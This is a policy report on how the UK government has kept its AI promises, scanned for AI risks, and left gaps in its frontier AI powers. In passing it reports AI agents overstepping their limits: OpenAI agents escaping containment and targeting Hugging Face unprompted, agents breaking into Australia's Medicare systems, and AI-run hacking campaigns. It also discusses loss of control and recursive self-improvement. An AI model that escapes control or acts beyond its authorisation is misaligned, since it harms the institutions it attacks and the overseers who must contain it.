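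The case for light guidance is that delay also harms people. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote that Britain must "continue to move fast" on AI. The government has estimated that widespread adoption could save £45 billion a year, though it hasn't made that a target. If a tool would save a benefits office 1,000 staff hours a week, the office would lose about 13,000 hours during a three-month wait for approval, while claimants waited for help. Laws are also slow to amend, and a small council may have nobody who can handle the paperwork.

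Each of these arguments is strongest for a different kind of tool. The Australian finance department's list includes uses such as drafting its annual report and writing up meetings, and a legal duty to audit each of those would waste time. The case for a legal duty is stronger for an agent that can stop somebody's benefits. The British standard already separates tools that significantly influence public decisions from those that don't, so Parliament could make the existing rule binding for the first group and leave guidance for the rest. Departments should be completing the standard's records anyway, so a legal duty would slow them down very little.

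The American inventories suggest that such a law would also need someone to check the records. This needn't be expensive. Reading 30 case files for each of the 125 tools on the British register, at an hour per file, would take 3,750 hours, or about a year's work for two or three people.

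## What governments promised and what they delivered

Governments also make commitments about their own AI work, meaning public promises to do a named thing, with or without a deadline. Checking whether a government kept a commitment should be easier than auditing a benefits office, but how easy it is depends heavily on how officials worded the commitment.

### A test for promises

An outsider can test a commitment by asking what exactly the government said it would do, who was responsible, when it was due, what public evidence there is that it happened, and how late it was.

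In its 2021 National AI Strategy, the UK government promised a White Paper on regulating AI, "to be published in early 2022". The Office for AI, a small unit shared by two departments, was responsible for delivering the whole strategy. The White Paper came out in March 2023, about a year late, though ministers may have had good reasons for the delay.

If the government had instead promised to "work with" regulators on a national position, a single meeting would have kept that promise. A promise to "coordinate" is just as easy to keep, since an official can do it by emailing a spreadsheet to six departments. Neither verb has an end point, so the government can never be clearly shown to have failed. A promise to "understand" something is even harder to check, because understanding happens in people's heads.

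A checkable promise can be as short as a vague one. For example, "The Office for AI will publish a new edition of the 2019 guide by September 2022" includes an owner, a product and a date.

Governments are sometimes being honest when they word a promise vaguely. A minister can't promise that an independent institute will finish its research by June, or that other countries will sign an agreement. But officials can set deadlines for their own part of the work, such as paying for a first draft or publishing whatever they have by the autumn.

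A weakness of the test is that it measures only whether a government kept its promises, not whether they were worth making. A government that promises only what it has nearly finished will get a perfect score, so officials may promise less if people judge them mainly on dated promises.

### Three promises from 2021

The strategy listed ten actions on governing AI. The last three, numbered 8 to 10, concern the subjects of this report:

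| | Action 8 | Action 9 | Action 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Work with the Turing Institute to "update the guidance" on AI ethics and safety | "Coordinate cross-government processes" for assessing long-term AI risks | Work with security, defence and research experts to "understand" how to prevent catastrophes |
| Owner | Office for AI, as owner of the whole strategy | Office for AI, by name | Office for AI, as owner of the whole strategy |
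| Deadline | "Next 12 months and beyond" | March 2022, for horizon scanning | "Next 12 months and beyond" |
| First clear public evidence | Four of eight workbooks, by December 2023 | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 |
| Delay | Impossible to calculate | About 20 months | Impossible to calculate |
| Result | Partly kept | Kept late, in another form | Probably kept, but hard to prove |

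The deadline of "next 12 months and beyond" comes from a summary table near the front of the strategy. It can never expire because "and beyond" sets no end date.

In the same table, ministers made a much firmer promise on long-term risks than they did in Action 9. They said they would "establish medium and long term horizon scanning functions" for AI safety within six months. Action 9, fifty pages later, mentions only coordinating processes and gives no date. The government's record is easier to defend if it is judged by the later wording.

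The AI Action Plan, a progress report the UK government published in July 2022, mentions none of the three actions but covers the other seven at least loosely. Several of those seven had produced results, such as a transparency standard, a roadmap for checking AI products and a Ministry of Defence policy statement. In *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, a law firm's commentary, Whittaker noted that it wasn't straightforward to match the outcomes in the report with the actions in the strategy. A list of the original actions with a line on each would have solved that and shown that three were missing.

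Despite the government's silence, work was under way on at least one of the three actions, the update to the ethics guidance. Under the strategy, the update was to include interactive workbooks to help public servants apply the 2019 guide. By December 2023 the Turing Institute had published the first four of eight workbooks and was preparing the rest, according to UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology. The Office for AI paid for part of the work. The first four were an introduction to AI ethics, two volumes on sustainability and one on fairness. The other four followed in 2024.

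The workbooks exist, so the government delivered at least part of Action 8. But ministers had also promised to update the guidance itself, to give public servants "the most current information". Nobody revised the 2019 guide, so a public servant who relied on it would not have known that anything had changed.

Public evidence of new horizon scanning by Action 9's March 2022 deadline is hard to find. The first public body that clearly fits the description is the AI Safety Institute (now AISI), in November 2023. In February 2024, the UK government said the institute's tests could act as an "early warning system for some of the most concerning risks". By then the government had also recruited CAIRF, the central risk team. Together, the two teams probably do more than the government planned in the strategy.

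The 20-month delay still matters because ChatGPT came out during it. A scanning team set up on time would have had about eight months to work before the release. It might not have predicted ChatGPT's success, but it could have told departments what language models could already do, and the first official guidance on generative AI might have taken less than 14 months.

Action 10 is the hardest to judge because ministers didn't promise anything that could be checked, such as a report, a plan or a meeting. AISI works with the security agencies, and British officials surely understand AI catastrophes better than they did in 2021, but the public record could look the same if they had learned very little.

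### The yearly updates that didn't appear

Ministers also promised to report on their own progress. In the strategy, they promised to publish "detailed and measurable plans" for its first stage by the end of 2021. The AI Action Plan came out more than six months later, in July 2022, and mostly listed what departments had already done.

The UK government said then that it would update the plan every year, which would have meant four updates by September 2026. That month, the government's page for the plan still showed a single entry in its history, from 18 July 2022.

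In the strategy, the government also promised to publish quantitative indicators at regular intervals so that it could hold itself to account. In 2022 ministers were still "developing appropriate metrics". The government has since published studies of the AI industry that count companies, revenue and jobs. These studies help readers judge whether the industry is growing, but not whether officials are assessing AI risks any better.

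The government has published a great deal about AI since 2022, including the White Paper and two plans under later governments, but it didn't organise any of these documents around the 2021 actions. Someone who wanted to know what happened to Action 9 had to work it out from press releases.

### Later promises

Later governments made firmer promises on some of the same subjects:

| Promise | Made | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
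|---|---|---|---|
| A central team to monitor AI risks | February 2024 | Already under way | The team exists, though its new department is unconfirmed |
| Consultation on an AI risk register for the whole economy | February 2024 | From spring 2024 | There is a register inside government, but apparently no public version or published consultation |
| A law on the most powerful AI models | July 2024 | No date | No bill and no timetable |
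| 50 actions on AI opportunities | January 2025 | Various | The government counted 38 as met in January 2026 |
| First meeting of the Responsible AI Advisory Panel | By early 2026 | March 2026 | Met on time |
| Interactive version of the ethics framework | By early 2026 | April 2026 | Unclear |
| New advice on buying AI | By early 2026 | April 2026 | Unclear |

The promises from February 2024 were much easier to check than those from 2021, because the UK government published a roadmap with a season or a date for most items. For example, it scheduled the first edition of what became the International AI Safety Report for spring 2024, and an interim version came out that May.

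In the roadmap, officials described the risk register as a "single source of truth" on AI risks that regulators, departments and outside groups could all use. They planned to consult selected experts to make sure it covered the full range of risks. CAIRF has a register, but outside groups can't read it, so the government has kept about half of this promise.

If central government published the AI risks it has identified, a council that wanted to buy an AI agent could look them up, and a university researcher could point out any that were missing. The government knows how to remove the sensitive parts, as it does for the National Risk Register.

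**The frontier AI bill.** Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Weeks later, the commitment was weaker in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws. Deniston, Edwards and Bond, in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, quote it as saying that the government "will seek to establish the appropriate legislation". This wording would allow the government to go years without legislating and still keep its promise.

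In June 2025 UK ministers delayed their AI regulation bill by at least a year, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, which cited The Guardian. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted a broader bill that covered copyright as well as safety. Adding copyright probably made the bill harder to pass, because AI companies disagree with musicians and publishers about it, and that dispute has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

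The next King's Speech, in May 2026, didn't mention an AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026). DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) reports that the government chose to put AI measures into bills on other subjects, such as policing and business regulation.

After Burnham replaced Starmer, Narayan said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reasons, reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought the copyright claim overstated the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued but is not forbidden to train. Narayan's reasons also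 leave out much of the danger, because most frontier models come from the United States and China, and an agent developed in California can attack a British hospital.

On 12 October Narayan sounded keener, promising in a Cabinet Office press release to "legislate wherever necessary". Some of the powers in a frontier AI bill may instead come through the cyber security bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that a government amendment to that bill would give officials broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

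In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still found no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require companies to report incidents, or stop a release. It also noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will act when it disagrees with AISI about safety.

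Burnham told another committee of MPs on 30 November that he wants common international principles before a British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes the G20 countries will agree on them at their summit in November 2027. He set no timetable for a bill. A bill introduced immediately after the summit would arrive at least 40 months after the first King's Speech.

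Burnham's order of events has some logic, because companies would find one set of rules easier to follow than 20, and Britain alone has little power over American and Chinese developers. But this order makes a British promise depend on the consent of every other G20 government. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit. At METR's latest doubling rate, AI agents will be completing tasks more than eight times as long by the time the summit takes place.

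In February 2024 the previous government had at least said what would persuade it to legislate. It would need to conclude, among other things, that existing measures were no longer adequate and that it couldn't be confident every relevant company would carry out voluntary measures effectively. The second condition looks easy to meet after a year in which Anthropic twice launched models without submitting them to AISI. But nobody was responsible for checking whether the conditions had been met, and they didn't bind a new government.

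The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 has 50 actions, mostly on computing power, data, skills and the use of AI. A year later, the UK government announced that it had met 38 of them. This reporting is a big improvement on the lack of updates after 2022. The update doesn't list the 12 unmet actions, but it directs readers to a public dashboard that tracks progress.

The government assessed its own progress, and it isn't clear what it counts as "met". Many of the achievements in the update are first steps. On AI tutoring, for instance, officials had announced trials but still had to invite companies to bid. They had also designated five zones for new data centres, and described the next task as moving "from designation to delivery". Designating zones would fulfil a promise to designate them, but a reader who sees "38 of 50" may assume the data centres have been built.

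A simple count also gives every action equal weight. Suppose each of the 12 unmet actions takes four times as much work as each of the others. The government would then have done 38 units of work out of 86 (38 + 12 × 4), or 44%. Reporting 76% is not dishonest, but easy actions tend to get finished first, so the last quarter of a plan usually takes much more than a quarter of the time.

The count is also a weak measure of progress on the older safety promises. AISI features prominently in the update, with £240 million from the 2025 spending review. The update omits the risk register and the frontier AI bill, so they couldn't lower the score.

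The Government Digital Service (GDS) gave a target month for each of its planned items on responsible AI. A copy of its page from June 2026 still listed the two items due in April 2026 as future plans. The same list included the advisory panel's first meeting, which had taken place in March, so evidently nobody had updated the page. We therefore can't tell from it whether GDS delivered the April items or missed the deadline.

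### The American record

In the United States, many of the early promises on AI were legal duties with deadlines. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University identified 45 requirements in two presidential orders, from 2019 and 2020, and a 2020 law, the AI in Government Act. Using public evidence, they could verify fewer than 40% of these requirements as implemented. Nearly half of the agencies they checked, including some known to use machine learning, had not published the required inventory of AI uses.

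Their result is a minimum, because an agency may meet a requirement without announcing it. But several of the requirements, such as the inventories, were meant to provide transparency, and an inventory that exists but is unpublished doesn't provide it.

Congress's auditors at the GAO, who can see documents that outside researchers can't, also found overdue requirements. The 2020 law required the White House budget office to issue guidance on AI to agencies by September 2021. In December 2023 the GAO reported that the office still hadn't issued the final guidance, and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. The office issued the guidance in March 2024, about 30 months late.

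Agencies did better with President Biden's order of October 2023, which set many deadlines only months away, and the White House monitored their progress. In September 2024, the GAO found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 requirements it reviewed, which covered managing AI and hiring people with AI skills and were due by the end of March 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

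So governments can miss deadlines, and the policies they do deliver may not last. But deadlines let an auditor calculate a delay, such as the 30-month one, which nobody can do for Action 8 or Action 10. In September 2025 the GAO published a list of 94 current AI requirements that apply across the federal government. Britain has no comparable list of its AI commitments, so a British auditor would have to compile one first.

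### Why promises lapse

Reorganisation is the most obvious possible explanation in Britain. The Office for AI moved into the new science and technology department, DSIT, in February 2023. A year later the government dropped the office's name and absorbed its work, so the unit responsible for the 2021 strategy no longer existed. In July 2026 the government divided DSIT among other departments.

Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described the result as responsibility for technology policy scattered across government. Two weeks after the announcement, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, said that where many of DSIT's teams would go "remains unconfirmed" (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). She also worried that the receiving departments might lack the capacity to give their new subjects enough attention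 (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026). During such a move, two departments can easily neglect a promise made by one team, because neither has to accept responsibility for it.

A shortage of staff explains the first gap better than reorganisation does. When the government left the three actions out of its July 2022 report, the Office for AI still existed and had not moved. As late as February 2023, the government had only about 20 people working on AI issues, while the strategy contained dozens of actions. Officials with too much to do will usually start with promises that have a date and a product, and postpone promises to "coordinate".

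Changed priorities seem to have mattered most for the frontier AI bill. Britain has had five prime ministers since September 2021. Boris Johnson's government wanted an AI industry, Rishi Sunak's added safety testing, Keir Starmer's put growth first, and Burnham's wants an international agreement. Liz Truss was not in office long enough to pursue any of these. A new government is entitled to change its mind, and voters may have chosen it for that reason, but it should say when it has done so. Ministers have never said they have abandoned the bill, so companies and campaigners have spent more than two years preparing for a law that may not pass.

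One defence ministers could offer of their record on the 2021 actions is that some of the work is secret. This is plausible for Action 10, because a report on how AI could help someone make a weapon would be dangerous to publish, but not for the ethics guidance. Even for Action 10, the government could still say whether and when it had finished a report, and who was responsible for acting on it. A parliamentary committee with access to secret material could check the rest.

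The second reply, that larger steps overtook the original promises, is much better. The country promised to coordinate some processes and ended up with an institute that has tested 30 frontier models, so it has not let the public down on that point. Going back to write the 2021 version of Action 9 would have been a waste of time. By the end of 2023 the AI team had grown to more than 160 people, about eight times its size in February, and most of that growth was unrelated to the strategy.

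AISI's staff, however, had no responsibility for the 2019 guide, the yearly updates or the public indicators. A few people could have finished these small, dull jobs in a month, but setting up a large new institute made them easier to forget.

The government could fix this with a small change to the dashboard it already has for its 50 AI Opportunities actions. It could add the older promises, with "replaced" as one of the possible results. Action 9 would then read "replaced by the AI Safety Institute, November 2023". For Action 8, the government would have to decide whether to write "partly met" or revise the 2019 guide.

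## Whether scanning changes government decisions

A government can scan for AI risks as promised and still make the same decisions it would have made without the scan. An evaluator therefore has to ask separately whether the scan was accurate, whether anyone with power read it, and whether it changed a decision.

A scan's accuracy is easier to check than its readership or its effect on decisions, provided it contains claims that have dates attached and could turn out to be false. Speeches that quote the scan and minutes of meetings where it was discussed are evidence that people read it. To show that it changed a decision, an evaluator has to know what the government would have done without the scan, which nobody can observe.

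The timing of a decision may not show whether a warning influenced it. Suppose officials warn a minister in March that AI agents can escape from test environments. Some agents do escape in July, and she restricts their use in September. The warning was accurate and she read it, but news coverage of the escapes might have led her to the same decision anyway. Or she might have acted quickly only because the warning had explained what an agent was. And if she had restricted agents in April and nothing had then gone wrong, the warning would have looked like a false alarm.

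An experiment would give better evidence. A central team could send a warning about agents to 20 of 40 departments, chosen at random. If 12 of those 20 then restricted their agents, compared with 5 of the others, the difference would be 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 29 points. That would show that the warning probably had an effect, but not how large it was. Evaluators can't run this experiment on a prime minister, because there is only one, so they have to rely on documents, dates and interviews. It would help if ministers' offices wrote down what they intended to do before each briefing.

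### What evaluations of foresight have found

British evaluators have mostly studied whether scans reach the right people. In his 2012 review of departments' horizon scanning, Jon Day found that the work was fragmented and had no reliable route to senior decision-makers. In response, the cabinet secretary set up a group of very senior officials to oversee the work, which ensured that it had some senior readers.

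In 2014, the Commons Science and Technology Committee reported that it wasn't convinced the new arrangements worked any better than earlier ones. It wanted more involvement from outsiders and a larger role for GO-Science. The government merged its scanning teams that year, which addressed part of the criticism. The merger improved the reporting line, but that isn't evidence that a scan changed anyone's decision.

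In 2021 the School of International Futures, a non-profit, compared several governments, including Finland's and Singapore's, for GO-Science. Using interviews and published material, its researchers found that foresight works best when leaders ask for it, trained people do it, and officials have to consider the results at a fixed point in planning. This is sensible advice, but the researchers mostly studied governments already known for foresight. Other governments may have done the same things without success, so the study can't show which features matter.

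The UK Covid-19 Inquiry could go much further because it had legal powers to demand documents and question witnesses under oath. Its chair, Heather Hallett, found in her first report, in July 2024, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Ministers knew that a pandemic was one of the gravest risks on the national register. But planners concentrated on influenza, relied too heavily on a single worst-case scenario, and thought more about coping with a virus than about stopping its spread.

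Officials also held an exercise on MERS, a coronavirus, in 2016 and a larger one on flu later that year. By June 2020 the government had finished work on only eight of the flu exercise's 22 lessons. The warning was roughly accurate and the right people read it, but most of the preparation still didn't happen.

Hallett recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios and holding regular national exercises. The government replied in January 2025 and held a large pandemic exercise that autumn. Its 2026 risk register still describes each risk using a reasonable worst-case scenario, so officials have changed their exercises more visibly than their method of assessing risk. No AI scan has had an evaluation as thorough as Hallett's, which took two years and followed a disaster.

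### Scoring the 2023 assessment

The UK government published an AI assessment in October 2023 that is unusually easy to check. The authors of *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* drew on intelligence as well as research, and defined their probability words in percentages. For example, "unlikely" means 25–35%. They looked about 18 months ahead, to spring 2025, though "to 2025" could also include the rest of that year. These are some of their main claims:

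| Claim | Stated chance | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress slows | 25–35% | Success on AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% to 50% | Correctly thought unlikely |
| Developers release larger, better language models | 95–100% | They released many | Right, but very easy |
| Open models overtake the best commercial ones | 10–20% | Open models stayed some months behind | Correctly thought unlikely |
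| Criminals use AI to commit more, and more sophisticated, fraud and abuse | 80–90% | A deepfake video call cost the engineering firm Arup about £20 million, and AI-made abuse videos multiplied | Right |
| AI fully automates hacking | 25–35% | AI did 80–90% of the work in one 2025 campaign | Correctly thought unlikely, but only just |
| Criminals use AI to create novel malware | "Less likely", with no figure | By August 2025 a criminal was selling ransomware written with Claude | Doubtful |
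| Political risks become as significant as digital ones | None | Researchers found 16 viral AI fakes in Britain's 2024 election and no sign that they affected the result | Probably overstated |
| Threats emerge that nobody anticipated | 95–100% | Some did | Almost impossible to get wrong |

The first five claims have both a percentage and a fairly clear outcome, so they can be graded with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts in which lower is better. Each claim's score is the squared difference between the middle of its stated range, written as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The five scores average 0.045, which is good compared with the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

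The score depends heavily on how "fully" is interpreted in the claim about hacking. In September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack about 30 organisations, and people stepped in at only a few points. If that attack counted as fully automated, the score would nearly triple, to 0.125. Five claims are also far too few to show that the authors' percentages are reliable.

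The short horizon was a bigger problem for anyone using the assessment to plan. A minister who read it in 2023 and gave automated hacking a low priority would have been right until spring 2025 but unprepared by that autumn. Defences can take years to build, so the assessment would have been more useful with a rough estimate for 2027, however uncertain.

The assessment also doesn't mention AI agents, although hobbyists had been experimenting with AutoGPT since that spring. It did predict unanticipated risks from the unpredictability of AI systems, and a longer discussion paper published with it covered loss of control. But a busy reader who turned to the short list of the most significant risks would have found cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, and nothing about AI systems acting beyond their instructions.

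The authors thought it highly likely that governments would lack full insight into companies' progress, and this claim has held up well. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in May 2024 a committee of MPs found that the new AI Safety Institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. Companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit six months earlier.

### Where the AI Safety Institute came from

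Prime Minister Rishi Sunak presented the 2023 risk papers in a speech on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, and announced the AI Safety Institute in the same speech. That timing alone does not show that the papers led to the institute.

The dates suggest that the risk papers did not prompt the government to create the taskforce or hold the summit. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. That same month, an open letter from researchers and business people called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In April the government announced the taskforce that later became the institute. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he announced the summit. By the time officials published the risk papers, the government already had the staff and money in place and had arranged the summit.

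Publicity about ChatGPT, warnings from the industry and Sunak's own interest explain most of this. Scanning may also have contributed before the public papers appeared. Officials could plausibly have been briefing ministers privately since the spring, and the taskforce itself was doing research by the summer. But those briefings would have competed with front-page news for ministers' attention.

The papers may have had more influence on what people discussed. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley singles out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, which also feature in the assessment. But the same officials were probably working on both texts, so the overlap could reflect their existing views rather than the assessment's influence.

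Scanning can also mislead a government. In early 2024 a House of Lords committee argued that the safety debate focused too much on catastrophic risks and neglected more immediate ones. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reports that the committee also wanted stronger safeguards against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink" in the science department and among regulators. If company leaders help persuade a prime minister that a risk is urgent, and then help define how officials measure it, the government may scan mainly for what interests those companies.

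The decision to create the institute looks better with hindsight. On 30 November 2026, Burnham credited Sunak with setting it up and called it a global asset, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute's later usefulness shows that a government can use a burst of public attention to build something that lasts, but not that a scan caused the institute's creation.

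### The October 2026 measures

The measures that Narayan announced on 12 October 2026 followed worrying test results and a summer of public incidents. He had cited both in Parliament on 7 September. He first described tests that AISI had published in May, which showed that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every five months. He then described the incidents, which OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had reported.

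The October measures probably don't all have the same cause:

| Measure | Earlier work or warning | Likely reason for acting in October |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to find flaws in more government software | Two pilots covering 548 code repositories | The pilots had worked |
| Plan how to respond when agents cause serious harm | Loss of control was on the AI risk register by February | The summer's incidents |
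| Consider reporting of near misses | A Conservative amendment in February | The incidents revived an existing idea |
| Explore hardware that could help verify developers' claims | Research on AI verification | Unclear, though it also suits British industry |

The response plan is the clearest evidence of whether scanning changes decisions. The government had identified loss of control as a risk by February, but in October Narayan said the government was taking "the first steps" towards a response to agent incidents. Starting in February would have given officials five months to prepare before OpenAI's agents escaped in July. They may have done some planning in secret, but the public evidence suggests that the register entry, though accurate, led to little action until something went wrong.

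According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face, which makes the escape look even more like something officials could have planned for. A response plan written in February would only have needed to anticipate that an agent might go somewhere its operator hadn't sent it, without predicting the company or the target.

Timing alone can't prove that the incidents caused the measures, because Burnham's government also took office in July. The new ministers might have acted on the May test results anyway once they had settled in. The US testing centre had been short of money and leadership, but in October the Trump administration announced that AI developers must report security incidents. Two governments with very different institutes moved in the same direction after the same summer, which is some evidence that the incidents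 mattered more than the quality of either government's scanning.

Incidents abroad added to the pressure, and MPs found this kind of danger much easier to picture than a doubling time. The day after the announcement, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reported Narayan's warning that a major attack on Britain like Australia's recent healthcare breach was "likely, if not inevitable". In that breach, OpenAI agents got into Australia's Medicare systems.

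The American political scientist John Kingdon described this pattern in 1984. He argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and political will come together, often briefly after a crisis. Near-miss reporting fits his account, because the proposal had been available since February but the government showed no public interest in it until agents had escaped. Even when scanning doesn't prompt a decision, it can be useful, since ministers in a hurry tend to choose from proposals that are ready.

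### What moved the prime minister in November

There is stronger evidence that AISI influenced what Burnham did at the end of November, because he told MPs that it had. The day before, AISI's directors had warned him in their letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported.

The directors were especially concerned about AI that helps build its successors. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter, describes a possible loop in which more capable AI does more of the research, which then produces more capable AI. If the loop needed no people at all, it would be "recursive self-improvement". People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and the institute gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

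But Burnham told MPs that conversations with AI companies and other leaders had also prompted his intervention. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before he got the letter, and had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, the group of large economies. The letter probably gave him a public, independent statement of something he was already hearing. That counts as influence, because MPs would have had good reason to distrust a warning that came only from companies selling AI.

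A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, probably AI-assisted, had also forced some of its services offline the week before. The Prime Minister's Office announced an investigation into the cause, a review of the lessons for other departments and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences. These measures follow directly from the attack, as does a planned amendment committing the government to review whether its own services should come under the new cyber security rules. The four guardrails for an international agreement are closer to AISI's letter. The new Cabinet committee could be a response to the attack, to the letter, or to the growing number of ministers responsible for parts of AI policy after DSIT's break-up.

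It will be hard to judge later whether the letter was accurate, because its main conclusion, that AI "could" advance faster than human control, would remain true even if nothing happened. A few dated predictions would fix this. For example, AISI could estimate the chance that by the end of 2027 a leading company will train a model without people choosing any of the experiments. Ministers wouldn't need to agree with the estimate for somebody to check it in 2028.

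### Warnings without powers

In 2024, MPs on the Commons science committee said the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators' powers proved inadequate, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Two years later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that these powers were inadequate. It opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put this evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before hearing from AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

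The committee's first report, *Guardrails for growth*, came out 36 days later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in Britain's framework, which fall at different points between a warning and a response:

| Stage | Gaps |
|---|---|
| Getting the evidence | No legal power to demand models, no independent check on safety claims, no required safety evidence before release, no compulsory incident reports, weak protection for whistleblowers |
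| Judging it | No definition of the harms and levels of risk that Britain will accept |
| Acting on it | Weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models, no power to restrict or stop a release, weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Afterwards | Weak rules on liability and compensation |

Half the gaps concern evidence, so ministers may not get the warning at all. As a recent example, Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about its use of AI for safety work. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but the public can't check them.

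The lack of power to stop a release matters most when everything else has worked. Suppose AISI finds, four days before a new model's planned launch, that the model can break into payment systems. AISI can tell the company and ministers, and a minister can telephone the chief executive, but the company can still launch if it thinks its safeguards are good enough. The Cabinet Office reported that in October Narayan asked companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. He had no general power to order this.

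The gap in judging evidence would remain even with that power. Rough's briefing for MPs, *AI safety* (2026), describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A test can show that a model succeeds at 40% of attacks, but somebody has to decide whether 40% is too many. The committee wants the government to make such decisions and answer to Parliament for them, rather than leave them to AISI, which is not a regulator, or to the companies.

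It seems right that AISI tests models but cannot block a launch. If it could, companies might tell its staff less, and a cautious tester would have a reason to exaggerate the risks. A minister could have that power instead, guided by AISI's evidence and a published threshold. The threshold would also protect companies from a minister who wanted to look tough after bad press.

The committee doesn't think a power to stop releases would be enough. It suggests combining new rules for known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The convention matters because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The duty to prevent harm would be the most useful against unforeseen risks, because Parliament wouldn't have to describe each danger in advance, but courts could take years to decide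 what the duty requires.

Ministers can't blame Britain's lack of powers entirely on industry resistance, because not all developers oppose new rules. OpenAI has called on governments to enact safety and security requirements for companies like itself. It may prefer rules that it helps to write, and large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones.

By early December the government had not published a formal reply to the committee. By convention it has two months, until about 18 January. In a September letter, before the hearings, Narayan (2026) told Byrne only that the government was still considering the full range of possible interventions. Burnham's four guardrails address some of the same issues as the committee, including independent checks and quick reporting of incidents, and Byrne told him that they echoed the committee's principles. But the guardrails are aims for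 an international agreement, whereas most of the gaps the committee identified concern British law. One guardrail is that "we" can step in when AI goes wrong, but it does not specify who would have the power to do so.

*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that the prime minister's timetable for the G20 could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office. On the morning of 2 December, Narayan was advising people to open a second bank account in case of attacks. The Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, published the same month, covers what Burnham's own government can do to prepare. Much of that work, such as rehearsing how to pay benefits without computers, needs no agreement from other countries.

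### Ways to make governments respond

Governments have tried several ways of making sure somebody acts on a warning. One is to give the scanners access to the head of government. Singapore put its foresight centre in the Prime Minister's Office, and Britain's AI Taskforce now has a chair who reports to Burnham. This route is fast. Burnham quoted AISI's letter to MPs a day after he got it. But it depends on one person's attention, which can shift quickly. Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how much more prominent AI had become since July. A scanner who had persuaded his predecessor, Keir Starmer, by June would have had to start again with Burnham in July.

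Finland's parliament does some of the country's scanning through its Committee for the Future, which began in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. The committee has 17 members from different parties. Each government must present a report on the future once per four-year term, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. This keeps long-term questions on parliament's agenda when a government falls, and it trains politicians who may later become ministers. But the committee rarely handles bills, so it mostly has to persuade others to act. A four-year cycle is also very slow for AI. At METR's latest rate, the length of task that agents can complete would double 13 times between reports.

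British select committees can move faster, as the business committee did, but they tend to react to the news and can't make the government reply on time. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on AI on 14 September 2026. The government's reply was due two months later and still hadn't appeared three days after that deadline.

A legal duty to respond is firmer. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the government must reply to its climate advisers' yearly progress report by 15 October. In Wales, public bodies must publish a response when the Future Generations Commissioner makes a recommendation to them, and give reasons if they decide not to follow it. Neither duty requires anyone to accept the advice. Officials can satisfy both with a vague response, but the response is public and the advisers can criticise it the next year.

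Requiring ministers to respond is probably the most useful design for AI warnings in Britain, because AISI already has access to the prime minister but no guarantee of an answer. Parliament could let AISI issue a formal warning a few times a year and give ministers 30 days to publish either what they will do and by when, or why they will do nothing. If the warning is secret, they could reply to a parliamentary committee with access to secret material. The limit would matter because a minister who had to answer 50 warnings would soon delegate them to staff who send standard replies.

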